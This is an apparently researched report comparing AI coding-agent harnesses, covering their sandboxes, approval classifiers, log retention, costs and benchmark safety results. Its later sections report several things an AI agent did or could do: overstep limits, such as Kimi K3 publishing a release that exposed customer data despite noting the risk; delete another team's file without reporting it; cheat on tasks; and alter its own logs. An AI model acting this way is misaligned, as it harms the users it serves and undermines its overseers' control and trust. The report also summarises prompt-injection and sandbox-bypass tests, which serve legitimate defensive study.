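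| Outbound network access | Only the hosts the customer lists, or everything except a safety blocklist | Open by default. The customer can block it or list up to 100 hosts. |
| Session history | Anthropic keeps it until the customer deletes it | OpenAI keeps it, and the customer can delete it |

Both services are still in beta. Neither gives customers the flat-rate discount that subscribers get in Claude Code or Codex.

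In Anthropic's limited network mode, the container can't reach any outside host until the customer adds one. But a single setting for installing software packages also opens GitHub, GitLab and other sites where people can upload files, so an agent with the right credentials could send data out through an approved site. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* says the company can change the list of sites this setting opens. OpenAI's restricted mode accepts only exact host names, so each subdomain or redirect needs its own entry.

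By default, shell commands in Managed Agents run without approval. The customer has to change the policy to require a person's consent or a check by the automatic mode. Anthropic doesn't count the time an agent spends waiting for a person's answer toward the session fee.

Files are kept for different lengths of time than logs. OpenAI may delete a sandbox after an hour with no activity and no automatic keep-alive signals. When a turn finishes, OpenAI copies anything in the output folder, and the customer can still download those copies after the sandbox is gone.

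Customers can read the logs, too. Anthropic lets them fetch a session's full event history. *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they can also export a record of every tool call and result through OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring data. OpenAI streams events to the customer's application and saves the session's items for later inspection. Anthropic doesn't keep a history of changes to sandbox settings, so a company that wants to know which network rules applied to an old session has to record them itself.

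Some companies have zero data retention agreements, under which a vendor doesn't store their prompts and outputs after answering. Neither hosted service qualifies, because both have to store a session to continue it. Companies also can't use Anthropic's service for medical records covered by the American privacy law HIPAA. OpenAI's *Agents API* offers data residency only in the United States, which could rule it out for companies that must keep data in Europe.

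### Bringing a sandbox

Both vendors let customers supply their own sandbox, an option Anthropic added in May 2026. A program called a worker runs on the customer's infrastructure and collects sessions from a queue at Anthropic. The harness stays at Anthropic and sends each tool request to the worker, which runs it locally and returns the result, as Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains.

This keeps the agent's working files and network traffic on the customer's side, but when the model reads a file, the worker sends the contents to Anthropic, which stores them as part of the session. A customer-supplied sandbox therefore doesn't make the service eligible for zero data retention at either company.

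The customer's firewall also doesn't control Anthropic's web search and fetch tools, because they still run on Anthropic's servers. A company that uses a firewall to decide which sites its agent may read has to restrict those tools separately.

The customer takes on other security work. Anthropic's *Security model* says the company doesn't inspect the customer's sandbox image, and that without outbound network limits a compromised command could reach other systems. Sandbox providers can do some of this work. Cloudflare's *Run Claude Managed Agents in a sandbox* offers an open-source template that gives each session its own sandbox and applies the customer's network policy. Blaxel, Cloudflare, Daytona, E2B, Modal and Vercel all support both Anthropic's and OpenAI's services, so a customer could change the harness and model but keep its sandbox provider.

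On November 12 Anthropic went further and opened a private beta in which the customer runs the harness as well.

| Version of Claude Managed Agents | Sandbox | Harness and session history | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Customer's sandbox, since May | Customer | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Fully self-hosted, since November | Customer | Customer | Anthropic or a cloud provider |

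The fully self-hosted version can call Claude through Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Google or Microsoft. A zero data retention agreement with Anthropic can cover these calls, because the customer stores the history in its own database. Prompts and tool results still leave the customer's network, because none of these options lets the customer host the model.

Anthropic also keeps some influence over the software. *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026), a reading of the documentation, reports that when the customer calls Claude directly through Anthropic, every request carries identifiers for the session, agent and environment. No setting turns them off. By default, if Anthropic's safety classifier declines a request, another Claude model, possibly a weaker one, may answer instead. The customer can disable this fallback, but if it stays on, they can learn of a switch only by reading the session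 history.

### Runtimes for several models

Claude Managed Agents is also available through Anthropic's platforms on Amazon's and Google's clouds. That gives companies another way to pay and sign in, but the service still runs only Claude models.

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which became generally available in October 2025, isn't tied to one model developer. It hosts agents built with different frameworks and lets them call models from Bedrock or elsewhere. The customer chooses the harness and can inspect it if it is open source, while Amazon supplies the isolated machines and monitoring. The customer doesn't have to depend on one company for both harness and model, but does have to maintain the harness, which is part of the work that Anthropic and OpenAI offer to take over.

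### What the same agent costs on the customer's own servers

Anthropic's price list gives the example of an hour-long Opus 5.5 session with 50,000 input tokens. If 40,000 of those come from the cache, the session's tokens cost 34.8 cents and the hosted runtime adds 8 cents.

MindStudio, which sells agent-building software, roughly estimates that a minimal setup on a customer's own servers costs $50 to $150 a month, excluding engineering time. The table uses $100. The labor figures are assumptions: an engineer costs $100 an hour, upkeep takes one hour a month for the hosted agent and six for the self-run one, and building the self-run system takes 160 hours.

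| Monthly cost | Claude Managed Agents | Customer's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $174 | $174 |
| Hosting | $40 | $100 |
| Upkeep | $100 | $600 |
| Construction, spread over two years | $0 | $667 |
| **Total** | **$314** | **$1,541** |

Hosting is $60 cheaper on the bills both kinds of customer receive, but most of the difference comes from labor. A company that installs an existing open-source harness could avoid most of the cost of building one and pay about $874. A company whose engineers already maintain a similar system might add another agent for little more than the price of the servers.

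How much labor a self-run system needs is uncertain, and much of the evidence comes from companies selling hosted alternatives. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, estimates that sandboxing, credentials, recovery and tracing take "months of infrastructure work". In *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*, Anthropic tells customers who host the sessions themselves to plan for engineers to set up and maintain them.

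The media company Every had similar trouble running dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented machines. According to ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Every's account, Every's staff had to restart crashed agents and renew expired logins by hand. Every moved to Managed Agents so its small team could work on the product instead.

A self-run system becomes cheaper only at a much larger scale. Excluding the cost of building it, it costs $600 a month more than Managed Agents before Anthropic's session fee. At $0.08 an hour, that fee reaches $600 at 7,500 hours a month, or about ten agents running day and night. If the customer also had to rent extra machines for those agents at $0.04 an hour, the break-even point would double.

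Larger token bills can change the result sooner. Botfarm's coding tasks typically cost $4 to $5 each, so 500 of them would cost at least $2,000 wherever the harness ran. The hosted runtime saves labor, but only a self-run harness could send the tasks to another company's model. If that model did the same work at half the price, the customer would save at least $1,000, more than the $560 difference between the $874 and $314 totals.

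OpenAI's lack of a harness fee doesn't necessarily make it cheaper, either. Adi's *OpenAI API pricing in 2026* lists GPT-6 Astra's September prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. With November's 20% cut for GPT-6.2 Astra, the tokens in Anthropic's example would cost $1 without caching, compared with 50 cents on Opus 5.5. OpenAI's sandbox would cost extra. The models may need different numbers of tokens for the same job, and even a modest difference would outweigh an 8-cent hosting fee.

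### Is a hosted runtime safer?

Hosting offers the most protection to a team that would otherwise run agents on ordinary machines with valuable files and passwords. Anthropic runs each session in a separate container and keeps the harness, session history and stored credentials outside it. For supported services, a proxy adds the credential to a request after it leaves the container. Hostile code in the container therefore can't directly read the credential or rewrite the session history. OpenAI also offers a credential vault, but agents can read any secret that a customer stores in an ordinary environment variable.

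An outside test by Pluto Security supports part of Anthropic's case. The firm tried to get around the network restrictions by removing the proxy settings, opening direct connections and contacting internal cloud addresses, but none of these attempts worked. It warned, however, that the container may be able to reach some of Anthropic's own infrastructure even when the customer hasn't listed it.

The vendor supplies the isolation, but the customer still has to choose safe settings. OpenAI's sandbox has open internet access by default, and Anthropic's default policy approves shell commands automatically. A new container protects other files on the customer's network, but it can't stop an agent from sending out data the customer gave it. Anthropic warns that "model behavior is not a security control" and recommends network limits and permission policies.

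Faster patching is a clearer advantage. Anthropic or OpenAI can fix a hosted harness once for all customers, while self-hosted copies stay vulnerable until someone updates them. *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a report by The New Stack that self-hosting customers have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. A small team with no one on call at night might struggle to meet that deadline.

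The same central control can spread a bad update just as fast. If a new release wastes tokens, as later versions of Qwen Code did, a company that runs its own harness can stay on an older version. Customers of a hosted runtime have less control over updates, and they would pay for the extra tokens.

Hosting the runtime probably improves vendors' detection of misuse less than it first appears, because they already see prompts and tool results from any harness that calls their models. Hosting also lets them see network traffic from the sandbox and stop a session while it is running. That could help with an agent that attacks other systems, but neither company has published evidence of how much more misuse it catches this way.

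Customers also have less opportunity to check the vendor's work. OpenAI publishes the code of the core Codex harness, so outsiders can study how it coordinates models and tools, but they can't confirm from the public code alone that OpenAI's servers run the same version. Customers of Anthropic's hosted service must rely more on documentation and outside tests.

OpenAI's July incident showed that even an expert vendor's isolation can fail, although it involved a research setup and not the sandbox OpenAI now sells. A flaw in a shared runtime could affect many customers at once, and an outage could cut off the model, the harness and the session history together. A company with its own harness could keep working through an outage if it had another model available.

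The stored history is also a security risk, because a breach at the vendor could expose months of source code and internal documents that agents had read. Customers can reduce this risk by exporting the logs they need and deleting old sessions. Companies that self-host also need a deletion policy. Anthropic's self-hosted server never deletes sessions based on age, so a company that doesn't set a deletion schedule builds up the same archive in its own database.

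## Who sets the sandbox and keeps the logs under each way of paying?

When an agent runs on the user's own machine, the harness determines whether the agent starts in a sandbox and who approves its actions. Those defaults are now nearly the same for subscribers and for people who pay by the token. The pricing plan has more effect on how long the vendor keeps the conversation, whether an employer can export it, and who pays when a second model checks an action.

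### Sandbox defaults

As of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex ran shell commands in a sandbox by default, blocked their network access and let them write only to the current workspace. It recommended read-only access for folders without version control. Users could remove both the sandbox and the approval prompts with a single flag. Claude Code's sandbox, by contrast, is off until someone turns it on, and it doesn't work on native Windows, where Codex has its own version.

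Even with Claude Code's sandbox on, some commands can run outside it. If a required Linux package is missing, Claude Code runs without the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can request to rerun it outside, and in auto mode the classifier approves or denies the request. Settings files in a downloaded project can also exempt commands from the sandbox, although these commands still go through the usual permission checks. Users can close these gaps with two settings. One makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start. The other prevents reruns outside the sandbox, and also overrides the project's exemptions if the user sets it at launch or an administrator sets it centrally.

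Pi has no built-in permission system or sandbox, and it runs with all the permissions of the user who started it. Its developers advise people who need stronger limits to run it in a container. OpenCode has permission rules, but they don't limit what a command can reach once it is running.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses and finds a similarly wide range of safeguards. They range from mini-SWE-agent, which only limits cost and the number of steps, to Codex, which combines command rules, a reviewing model and sandboxes for three operating systems. The study doesn't test how well these designs work.

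OpenAI lets subscribers use a ChatGPT plan in Pi, so a programmer can switch from Codex to Pi at no extra cost but would lose Codex's sandbox. Switching Codex from a ChatGPT login to an API key changes how the programmer pays but leaves the sandbox in place.

### Who approves an action

For a few months in 2026, Claude Code's default approval mode depended on how the user paid. From August 14, new sessions on the flat-rate plans started in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions, while Enterprise, API and cloud customers had to opt in. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. Sessions at companies that have applied Anthropic's settings for medical records still start in manual mode.

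In auto mode, Claude Code lets most file reads and edits in the working folder through without review. It sends the classifier nearly every other action that the user's rules don't settle. Its review requests include the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file, but not tool results, so hostile text in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending secrets outside the project, deploying to production and overwriting shared code history. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

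In recent versions, `claude -p` and the Agent SDK start in manual mode. Because no user is there to approve actions while a script runs, they refuse any action that needs approval unless the developer has approved it in advance or chosen another mode. The many subscribers who run scripts on their included allowance therefore have to decide beforehand what those scripts may do.

By default, Codex asks the user to approve actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that users can choose to replace this manual approval. The reviewer doesn't see commands that stay inside the sandbox. It refuses critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorization. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

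OpenCode's earlier documentation described a default that allowed every operation without approval, while version 2 asks the user for approval whenever no rule matches. Users can still approve everything with one line of configuration or the `--auto` flag, according to Learn OpenCode, a third-party tutorial.

Pi runs its built-in tools without requiring the user's approval, and a new installation has none of the protections that users can add through extensions. *A Pi setup with permission, sandbox, and auto-review* describes how ptgamr added such protections after finding a container awkward for projects that depend on Docker.

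Claude Code's classifier has a rule that stops Claude from launching another agent that would run without human approval or a sandbox. The rule seems to cover Pi with its default settings, but it doesn't stop a person from starting Pi directly.

### What stays on the machine and what the vendor keeps

Claude Code keeps its plain-text transcripts for 30 days by default, according to a May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Data usage*, and the user can change that period. The transcripts are ordinary files on the machine where the agent works, so an agent with enough access could alter the record of its own actions. Auto mode blocks writes to them by default, but someone who skips all permission checks loses that protection.

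Codex also leaves logs on the machine, which Willison used to estimate what his usage would have cost. It can send a record of approvals, tool results and other events to a company's own monitoring system through OpenTelemetry. That export is off by default, and it leaves out prompt text unless the company chooses to include it.

Pi stores each project's session history in a folder under the user's home directory. Agent Safehouse's *Pi Coding Agent* shows that the same parent folder holds the file with the user's API keys and login tokens. The sessions can also contain credentials from the conversation, so Pi's developers tell users to review sessions before sharing them.

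Anthropic receives the prompts and outputs from Claude Code, along with operational data such as response times and errors. As of May, it kept individual subscribers' data for 30 days, or for five years if they let the company train models on it. The standard period for Team, Enterprise and API customers was also 30 days, and Anthropic didn't train on their code or prompts unless they chose to provide them for training. A programmer who moves from a Max plan to an API key therefore gets different data terms.

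Responsibility for processing data depends on the cloud platform. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud provider is responsible on Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, while Anthropic remains responsible on Microsoft Foundry. As of May, Claude Code turned off usage metrics and error reports by default on these platforms. But whichever provider ran the model, Claude Code still sent a site's hostname to Anthropic to check against a blocklist before fetching a web page, unless the user disabled the check.

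| Harness and payment | Sandbox at first launch | Who approves actions | Who keeps the conversation, besides the user | What an administrator can lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, individual subscription | Off | Classifier | Anthropic, for 30 days, or five years if the subscriber allows training | No central administrator |
| Claude Code, API key | Off | Classifier | Anthropic, normally for 30 days, with no storage for some customers by agreement | Sandbox, permission modes and rules |
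| Claude Code, Amazon Bedrock | Off | Classifier, with supported models | Amazon, under its own policies | Sandbox, permission modes and rules |
| Codex, ChatGPT plan | On, with no network | User | OpenAI, under the plan's terms | Sandbox, approvals, reviewer and hooks |
| Codex, API key | On, with no network | User | OpenAI, under the API account's settings | The same, through files on each machine |
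| OpenCode, ChatGPT login or API key | Not part of its permission rules | User, if no rule matches | Whoever supplies the model | Claude Code's and Codex's managed rules don't apply |
| Pi, ChatGPT login or API key | None | Nobody | Whoever supplies the model | Claude Code's and Codex's managed rules don't apply |

In the two vendor harnesses, users can change the sandbox and approval settings unless an administrator has locked them. In OpenCode and Pi, a company that wants firm limits has to secure the machine, container or network around the harness, or maintain its own configuration.

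### Which plans include which safeguards

Price tiers limit access to records and central control much more than access to the safeguards on the machine. A $20 Claude Pro subscriber can use the same sandbox and classifier as a large company, but doesn't get an administrator's audit trail, an export for compliance staff or the option of zero data retention.

The table combines Anthropic's current documentation with CodeNote's *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan*, which compared the Team and Enterprise features on Claude's pricing page in mid-2026.

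| Feature | Pro, Max and Ultra | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox and auto mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Central control of settings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Audit logs | No | No | Yes, with a 180-day export |
| Compliance API | No | No | Yes |
| Custom retention period | No | No | Yes |
| Zero data retention for Claude Code | No | No | For qualified accounts |

The Compliance API lets a company retrieve records of its employees' use. Those records left out conversations when CodeNote described the API, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, they now include transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' machines, stored for six years by default. Enterprise customers can therefore have their transcripts kept for much longer than an individual's, or for much less time if they qualify for zero data retention. The API doesn't capture local sessions under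 zero data retention.

To get these records, a firm also has to give up the flat price. A developer who uses $200 of Claude a month at API prices costs $220 on the Enterprise plan but could stay within a $100 Max plan. The extra $120 buys other things too, but a small firm that wants audit logs has to pay it for every such developer.

A company that pays by the token can ask Anthropic for zero data retention on its API account. The arrangement covers Claude Code when it runs with that account's keys. It also covers most ordinary API calls, so it could apply to OpenCode as well. No individual subscription qualifies, not even the $200 Ultra plan.

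OpenAI's individual plans also lack central controls. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, as of June administrators on ChatGPT Business or Enterprise could set rules online to forbid full access, require the reviewing agent, block particular commands and stop Codex from reading files that hold secrets. They could also make Codex run the company's own checking scripts, though the company had to install those scripts on each machine.

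Codex started without the online rules if it had no valid stored copy and couldn't download them. A technically capable company could avoid this by installing the same rules as a system file or through device-management software, neither of which required a Business or Enterprise plan. So the more expensive plans mostly made the rules easier to distribute.

Exports are more closely tied to payment. According to OpenAI's *Governance*, the Codex records that enterprises could export in June for audits included prompts, responses, user identities, times and token counts. But Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Governance APIs*, reports that this export leaves out sessions that use an API key. If a company's automated test system runs Codex with a key, its security team may not see those runs in the export, even though the harness is the same. Vaughan recommends signing in with ChatGPT for automated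 jobs too.

It is unclear whether the export covers Codex on employees' machines. Vaughan says it does when the employee signs in with ChatGPT. The security company PromptArmor says in *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* that it doesn't, quoting OpenAI's statement that "Usage in local environments is not available." In May, OpenAI's *Admin Setup* promised zero data retention for Codex's command-line program and editor extension. That fits PromptArmor's account, since OpenAI can't export conversations it hasn't stored. But OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* announced Codex usage logs in December 2025. A company that depends on the export should run a test session and check whether the session appears in it.

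Codex's OpenTelemetry export can fill some of this gap without an Enterprise plan. But PromptArmor warns that employees can change the managed defaults during a session, including the one that turns the export on. It recommends keeping the record with an enforced hook, a script that Codex runs at set points.

An individual subscriber has fewer records to rely on. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the main record of what happened is probably a text file on the same computer. The subscriber can back up that file for free, but nobody else does it for them.

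### Who pays for a safety check?

A second model that reviews an agent's actions has to read part of the conversation each time. If it makes *n* reviews, each reading *t* tokens and writing *o*, the cost without caching is

*C* = *n*(*p*<sub>u</sub>*t* + *p*<sub>o</sub>*o*)

where *p*<sub>u</sub> and *p*<sub>o</sub> are the prices of uncached input and output.

Reviewing risky actions could nearly double the bill for a Claude Code session. Anthropic's sample session on Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 55 cents. If a session included 20 risky actions, and each review read 8,000 tokens and wrote 100, using the same model as the reviewer would add 51 cents. Each review would cost 2.55 cents, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The action and token counts are assumptions, since Anthropic says only that its classifier uses "a small number of extra tokens per tool call." Claude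 Code's default reviewer is Claude Sonnet 5, but users can choose another model.

Caching lowers this cost considerably. If nine-tenths of the text in each later review comes from the cache, all 20 reviews cost about 16 cents. At 100 such sessions a month, the reviews would add about $16 to a metered bill.

| How the user pays | Who bears the $16 of monthly reviews |
|---|---|
| Claude Code on Pro, Max, Ultra or Team | Anthropic. At about 25 cents per API dollar, the reviews cost it $4. |
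| Codex on a ChatGPT plan | The subscriber, through a smaller remaining allowance |
| Claude Code on Enterprise, an API key or a cloud provider | The customer, unless the server does the review |
| An independent harness with its own reviewer and an API key | The user |

The Codex row is based on the assumption that Codex's reviewer uses a similar amount. In June, OpenAI warned that automatic reviews could add to a subscriber's usage. Anthropic also used to count its own automatic reviews toward usage, but stopped charging flat-rate customers for them on August 7, a week before making auto mode their default, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

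Anthropic planned to drop the charge for everyone else within about a month. According to its current documentation, separate classifier calls still count toward usage for Enterprise, API and cloud customers. But Anthropic is moving the review onto its own servers, where it happens as part of the ordinary model request, without a separate call. If a company routes its traffic through software that removes the results of this review, Claude Code goes back to making separate classifier calls and warns customers who are charged for them.

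A sandbox can also reduce the number of reviews. When Codex runs a project's tests inside its sandbox, the command needs no approval, so it isn't sent to the reviewer. In Claude Code with the sandbox off, the same command usually goes to the classifier unless the user has already allowed it. Restricting commands from the start can therefore lower the cost of checking them.

Repeated tests also use more tokens, because the model rereads the conversation after each one. With 100,000 cached tokens on Opus 5.5, an API customer pays at least 20 cents more for ten extra test runs, while a subscriber uses up part of their allowance.

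Flat pricing removes most of the user's reason to skip such checks, but it gives the vendor a reason to spend less on them. The vendor could use a cheaper reviewer or review fewer actions, and subscribers might not notice. Under metering, users can see what each check costs and may decide to skip it.

### Do people switch the checks off?

Many Claude Code users skip permission checks, although the evidence suggests they do so more to save time than money. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips these checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

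Other users weaken the checks with permanent rules. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed general programming tools such as Python, which can do nearly as much. The share with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it is on.

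Users who keep the prompts may not read them closely, since they approve 97% of them. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

Anthropic published these figures to promote auto mode. The data on rules predates the August change, so fewer people may skip the checks now. Anthropic also hasn't broken the figures down by payment method, so they can't show whether API customers drop checks to save tokens. It stopped charging for the classifier, which suggests it thought the cost might put people off, but that is indirect evidence.

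Some users evidently still want fewer checks. Even the mode that skips permission checks normally stops for confirmation before running a command that would delete the user's home folder. Anthropic has since added a setting that removes this prompt too, but recommends it only for isolated machines whose contents the user is prepared to lose.

### What vendors can see and stop in another developer's harness

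When someone uses Claude in OpenCode, Anthropic still receives the conversation, including tool results, but not the permission prompts, the sandbox settings or a command's network traffic. If a command reads a thousand files and returns just the word "done", Anthropic receives only that word.

This limits what the vendor can stop. It can refuse to produce a reply, limit the number of requests or close the account. Once the vendor has sent a request to run a command, the independent harness controls whether the command runs. If the vendor notices a problem on the next turn, it can withhold further instructions, but it can't stop a program that is already uploading files.

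Claude Code lets Anthropic intervene earlier, because server-side review returns a verdict before the command runs. If the server checks the session but returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. Anthropic could also scan tool results from an independent harness for hostile instructions, since they reach the same servers, but it offers that scan as part of auto mode.

Vendors can also try to detect which harness sent a request, but they sometimes get it wrong. MindStudio's *Anthropic's OpenClaw and Hermes Detection Controversy* reports that a subscriber to the $200 plan was charged $200.98 for extra usage after using only 13% of his weekly limit. In a test, another user put the word "OpenClaw" in a data file in an otherwise empty project, and Claude Code refused his requests or billed him extra. MindStudio sells a competing product, so this is weak evidence. If the account is right,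 Anthropic was relying partly on text in the conversation, so a request that only mentioned a harness could be treated as coming from it.

Under zero data retention, Anthropic can still flag a conversation as it happens and keep it for up to two years, but it can't investigate unflagged conversations later because it never stored them. Its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, normally require 30 days of retention wherever customers use them. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the stored data stays with the cloud provider. Eligible organizations can use these models with zero retention under a separate program, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the safety records in the customer's own storage. For everyone else, switching from Claude Code to OpenCode doesn't remove the 30-day requirement.

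## Are vendor-run harnesses safer than independent ones?

The evidence so far doesn't show that vendor-run harnesses are safer than independent ones. When researchers change only the harness, the vendor's own is sometimes safer and sometimes less safe, and independent harnesses differ widely from one another. But the two broadest comparisons ran the harnesses with permissive settings, so they don't measure how much protection the vendors' permission checks and sandboxes add.

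### What a fair comparison needs

To compare harnesses fairly, researchers have to run the same model on the same tasks in each one and count a specific harm, such as leaked passwords, deleted databases or faked results. They have to check for the harm directly, because the transcript may not show it. When an agent installs a malicious package, for example, the transcript may show only a successful installation while the package sends passwords to an attacker. Researchers also have to distinguish safety from incompetence, since an agent that can't install the package won't leak passwords through it.

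*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to meeting these conditions. It pairs each of 212 risky software tasks with a harmless twin that requires the same skills. After each run, a program checks files, databases and server logs for harm. The team tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five harnesses, running every task and every twin four times. They scored each combination only on tasks whose twin it had completed all four times, and counted a task as harmful if any of its four runs caused harm.

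| Model | Vendor's own harness | OpenCode | Pi | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9% (Claude Code) | 23.7% | 27.7% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.8% (Claude Code) | 50.8% | 57.1% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.6% (Codex) | 56.5% | 57.4% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.4% (Codex) | 66.5% | 64.1% | 68.4% |

The percentages are the share of scored tasks in which the agent caused harm. Claude Code had the lowest rate with Opus 4.8, but it beat OpenCode by only 2.8 percentage points, or about five tasks. With Opus 4.6, OpenCode did slightly better. Codex had the highest rate with both OpenAI models. For a Claude Code user, the model mattered more than the harness. Moving from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 cut the rate by 32 points, while the largest gap between harnesses with either model was about 14 points.

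The harness made a much bigger difference with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The model caused harm in 28% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent, 43% in Claude Code, 44% in OpenCode and 77% in Codex. Yet it completed the same share of harmless twins in mini-SWE-agent and Codex.

Codex's instructions may explain part of its poor result. They tell the agent to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", while Pi and mini-SWE-agent include no such guidance. In one Codex run, the user asked the model Kimi K3 to let people download internal support files without logging in. In its reasoning, the model noted that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then cited Codex's instructions to work autonomously, made the change and published the release. In another run of the same task, it stopped.

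The test's main limitation is that Feng and colleagues ran Codex without its approvals or sandbox, and Claude Code without its permission checks. In that example, Codex's default settings would probably have required the user's approval to publish the release, because the sandbox blocks network access. The results compare the harnesses' instructions, tools and loops, but leave out some of the main safeguards that Codex and Claude Code users normally have.

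### Attacks that persist between sessions

Some attacks take effect in a later session. An agent reads hostile text, the harness saves it in a memory file or a reusable skill, and the saved text then affects a harmless task. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 328 such cases in seven harnesses, using the most permissive settings each one supported.

The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 4.0% of cases in Codex and 5.2% in OpenClaw, a difference of about four cases, and OpenClaw couldn't run all 328. For Kimi K3, the rates were 8.9% in its vendor's harness, Kimi Code, and 10.8% in the independent Hermes Agent, again on incomplete sets of cases. Both comparisons slightly favor the vendor's harness, but Zhang and colleagues ran each case only once, so chance could account for gaps this small.

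The same GPT model did much worse in Claude Code, where 16.9% of the attacks succeeded. This result may not show how safe Claude Code is with Claude. Feng and colleagues chose not to run GPT models in Claude Code because it drops their hidden reasoning data between steps. If that also happened in Zhang and colleagues' test, the model was working without its earlier reasoning. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 1.3% of the attacks succeeded in Claude Code.

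A smaller comparison favors Claude Code more clearly. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tried to plant lasting hostile instructions in the files that harnesses load for guidance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack worked in 13 of 30 cases in Claude Code, 21 of 30 in OpenClaw and 20 of 30 in Nanobot, another independent harness. Thirty cases are too few to estimate the gap precisely. The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks in Claude Code than in OpenClaw.

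*AgentHazard* (2026) found that OpenClaw was particularly vulnerable to attacks hidden in build steps or software dependencies, which succeeded 70% of the time. Against Claude Code, average success rates for different types of attack ranged from 38% to 54%, so neither harness was close to safe in that test.

### The same attack, caught in one harness and missed in another

Which harness is safer can also depend on the attack. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) asked agents to set up software projects whose documentation led them to install dangerous packages. They ran Claude models in both Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line harness independent of Anthropic.

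In one attack, the documentation pointed to an untrusted package source on the user's own machine. Opus 4.8 caught this in all ten Claude Code runs but in only nine of 30 Copilot runs. When the untrusted source was an outside website, however, Sonnet 4.6 caught the attack in all ten Copilot runs and in none of the ten Claude Code runs.

Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to a pause before Claude Code runs a command, which gives the model a chance to act on anything suspicious it has detected. They attribute the second to security instructions in Copilot's prompt, which lead the model to treat unfamiliar outside sites with caution. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment swapped whole harnesses and didn't test either feature separately.

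Some failures occurred regardless of who made the harness. When a project specified an old package version with a publicly known security flaw, all nine combinations of harness and model installed it in all 30 runs. Opus 4.8 often warned the user, but only after the installation. None of the four harnesses automatically checked a package's name, source or version before installing it. Bagmar and Saraf wrote such a check, and it closed most of the gap without relying on the model's judgment.

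### Differences among independent harnesses

Independent harnesses vary so much in safety that their average is a poor guide to any one of them. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) put hostile instructions into 128 simulated work tasks and ran four models in OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
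|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

With GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. A language model judged the outcomes, but it agreed with automatic checks about 90% of the time, so its mistakes probably don't explain a gap that large.

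In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 identified a security risk in 92% of runs, yet more than half of the attacks still succeeded. The most dangerous stage in all three harnesses was configuration, where an agent sets up connections, passwords and security rules. Legitimate jobs at that stage often involve changing security settings, so a harmful change is harder to spot.

Running a model in another developer's harness can also weaken its refusals, even though its safety training is unchanged. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested models with and without harnesses built for scientific research. An automated method of rewording harmful requests succeeded 2% of the time against GPT-5.5 alone, but 38% to 60% of the time when the model ran in one of these harnesses. Some other combinations of model and harness were safer than the model alone. These harnesses aren't coding agents, so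 the numbers may not apply to OpenCode or Pi.

### Safety scores that don't name the harness

An agent's safety score depends on both its model and its harness, but published scores are usually listed under the model's name alone. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, lists how often agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The home page lists these scores by model without naming the harness.

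*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. A harness could affect the result of a task like this by requiring approval before a deletion, or by telling the agent to finish without asking questions.

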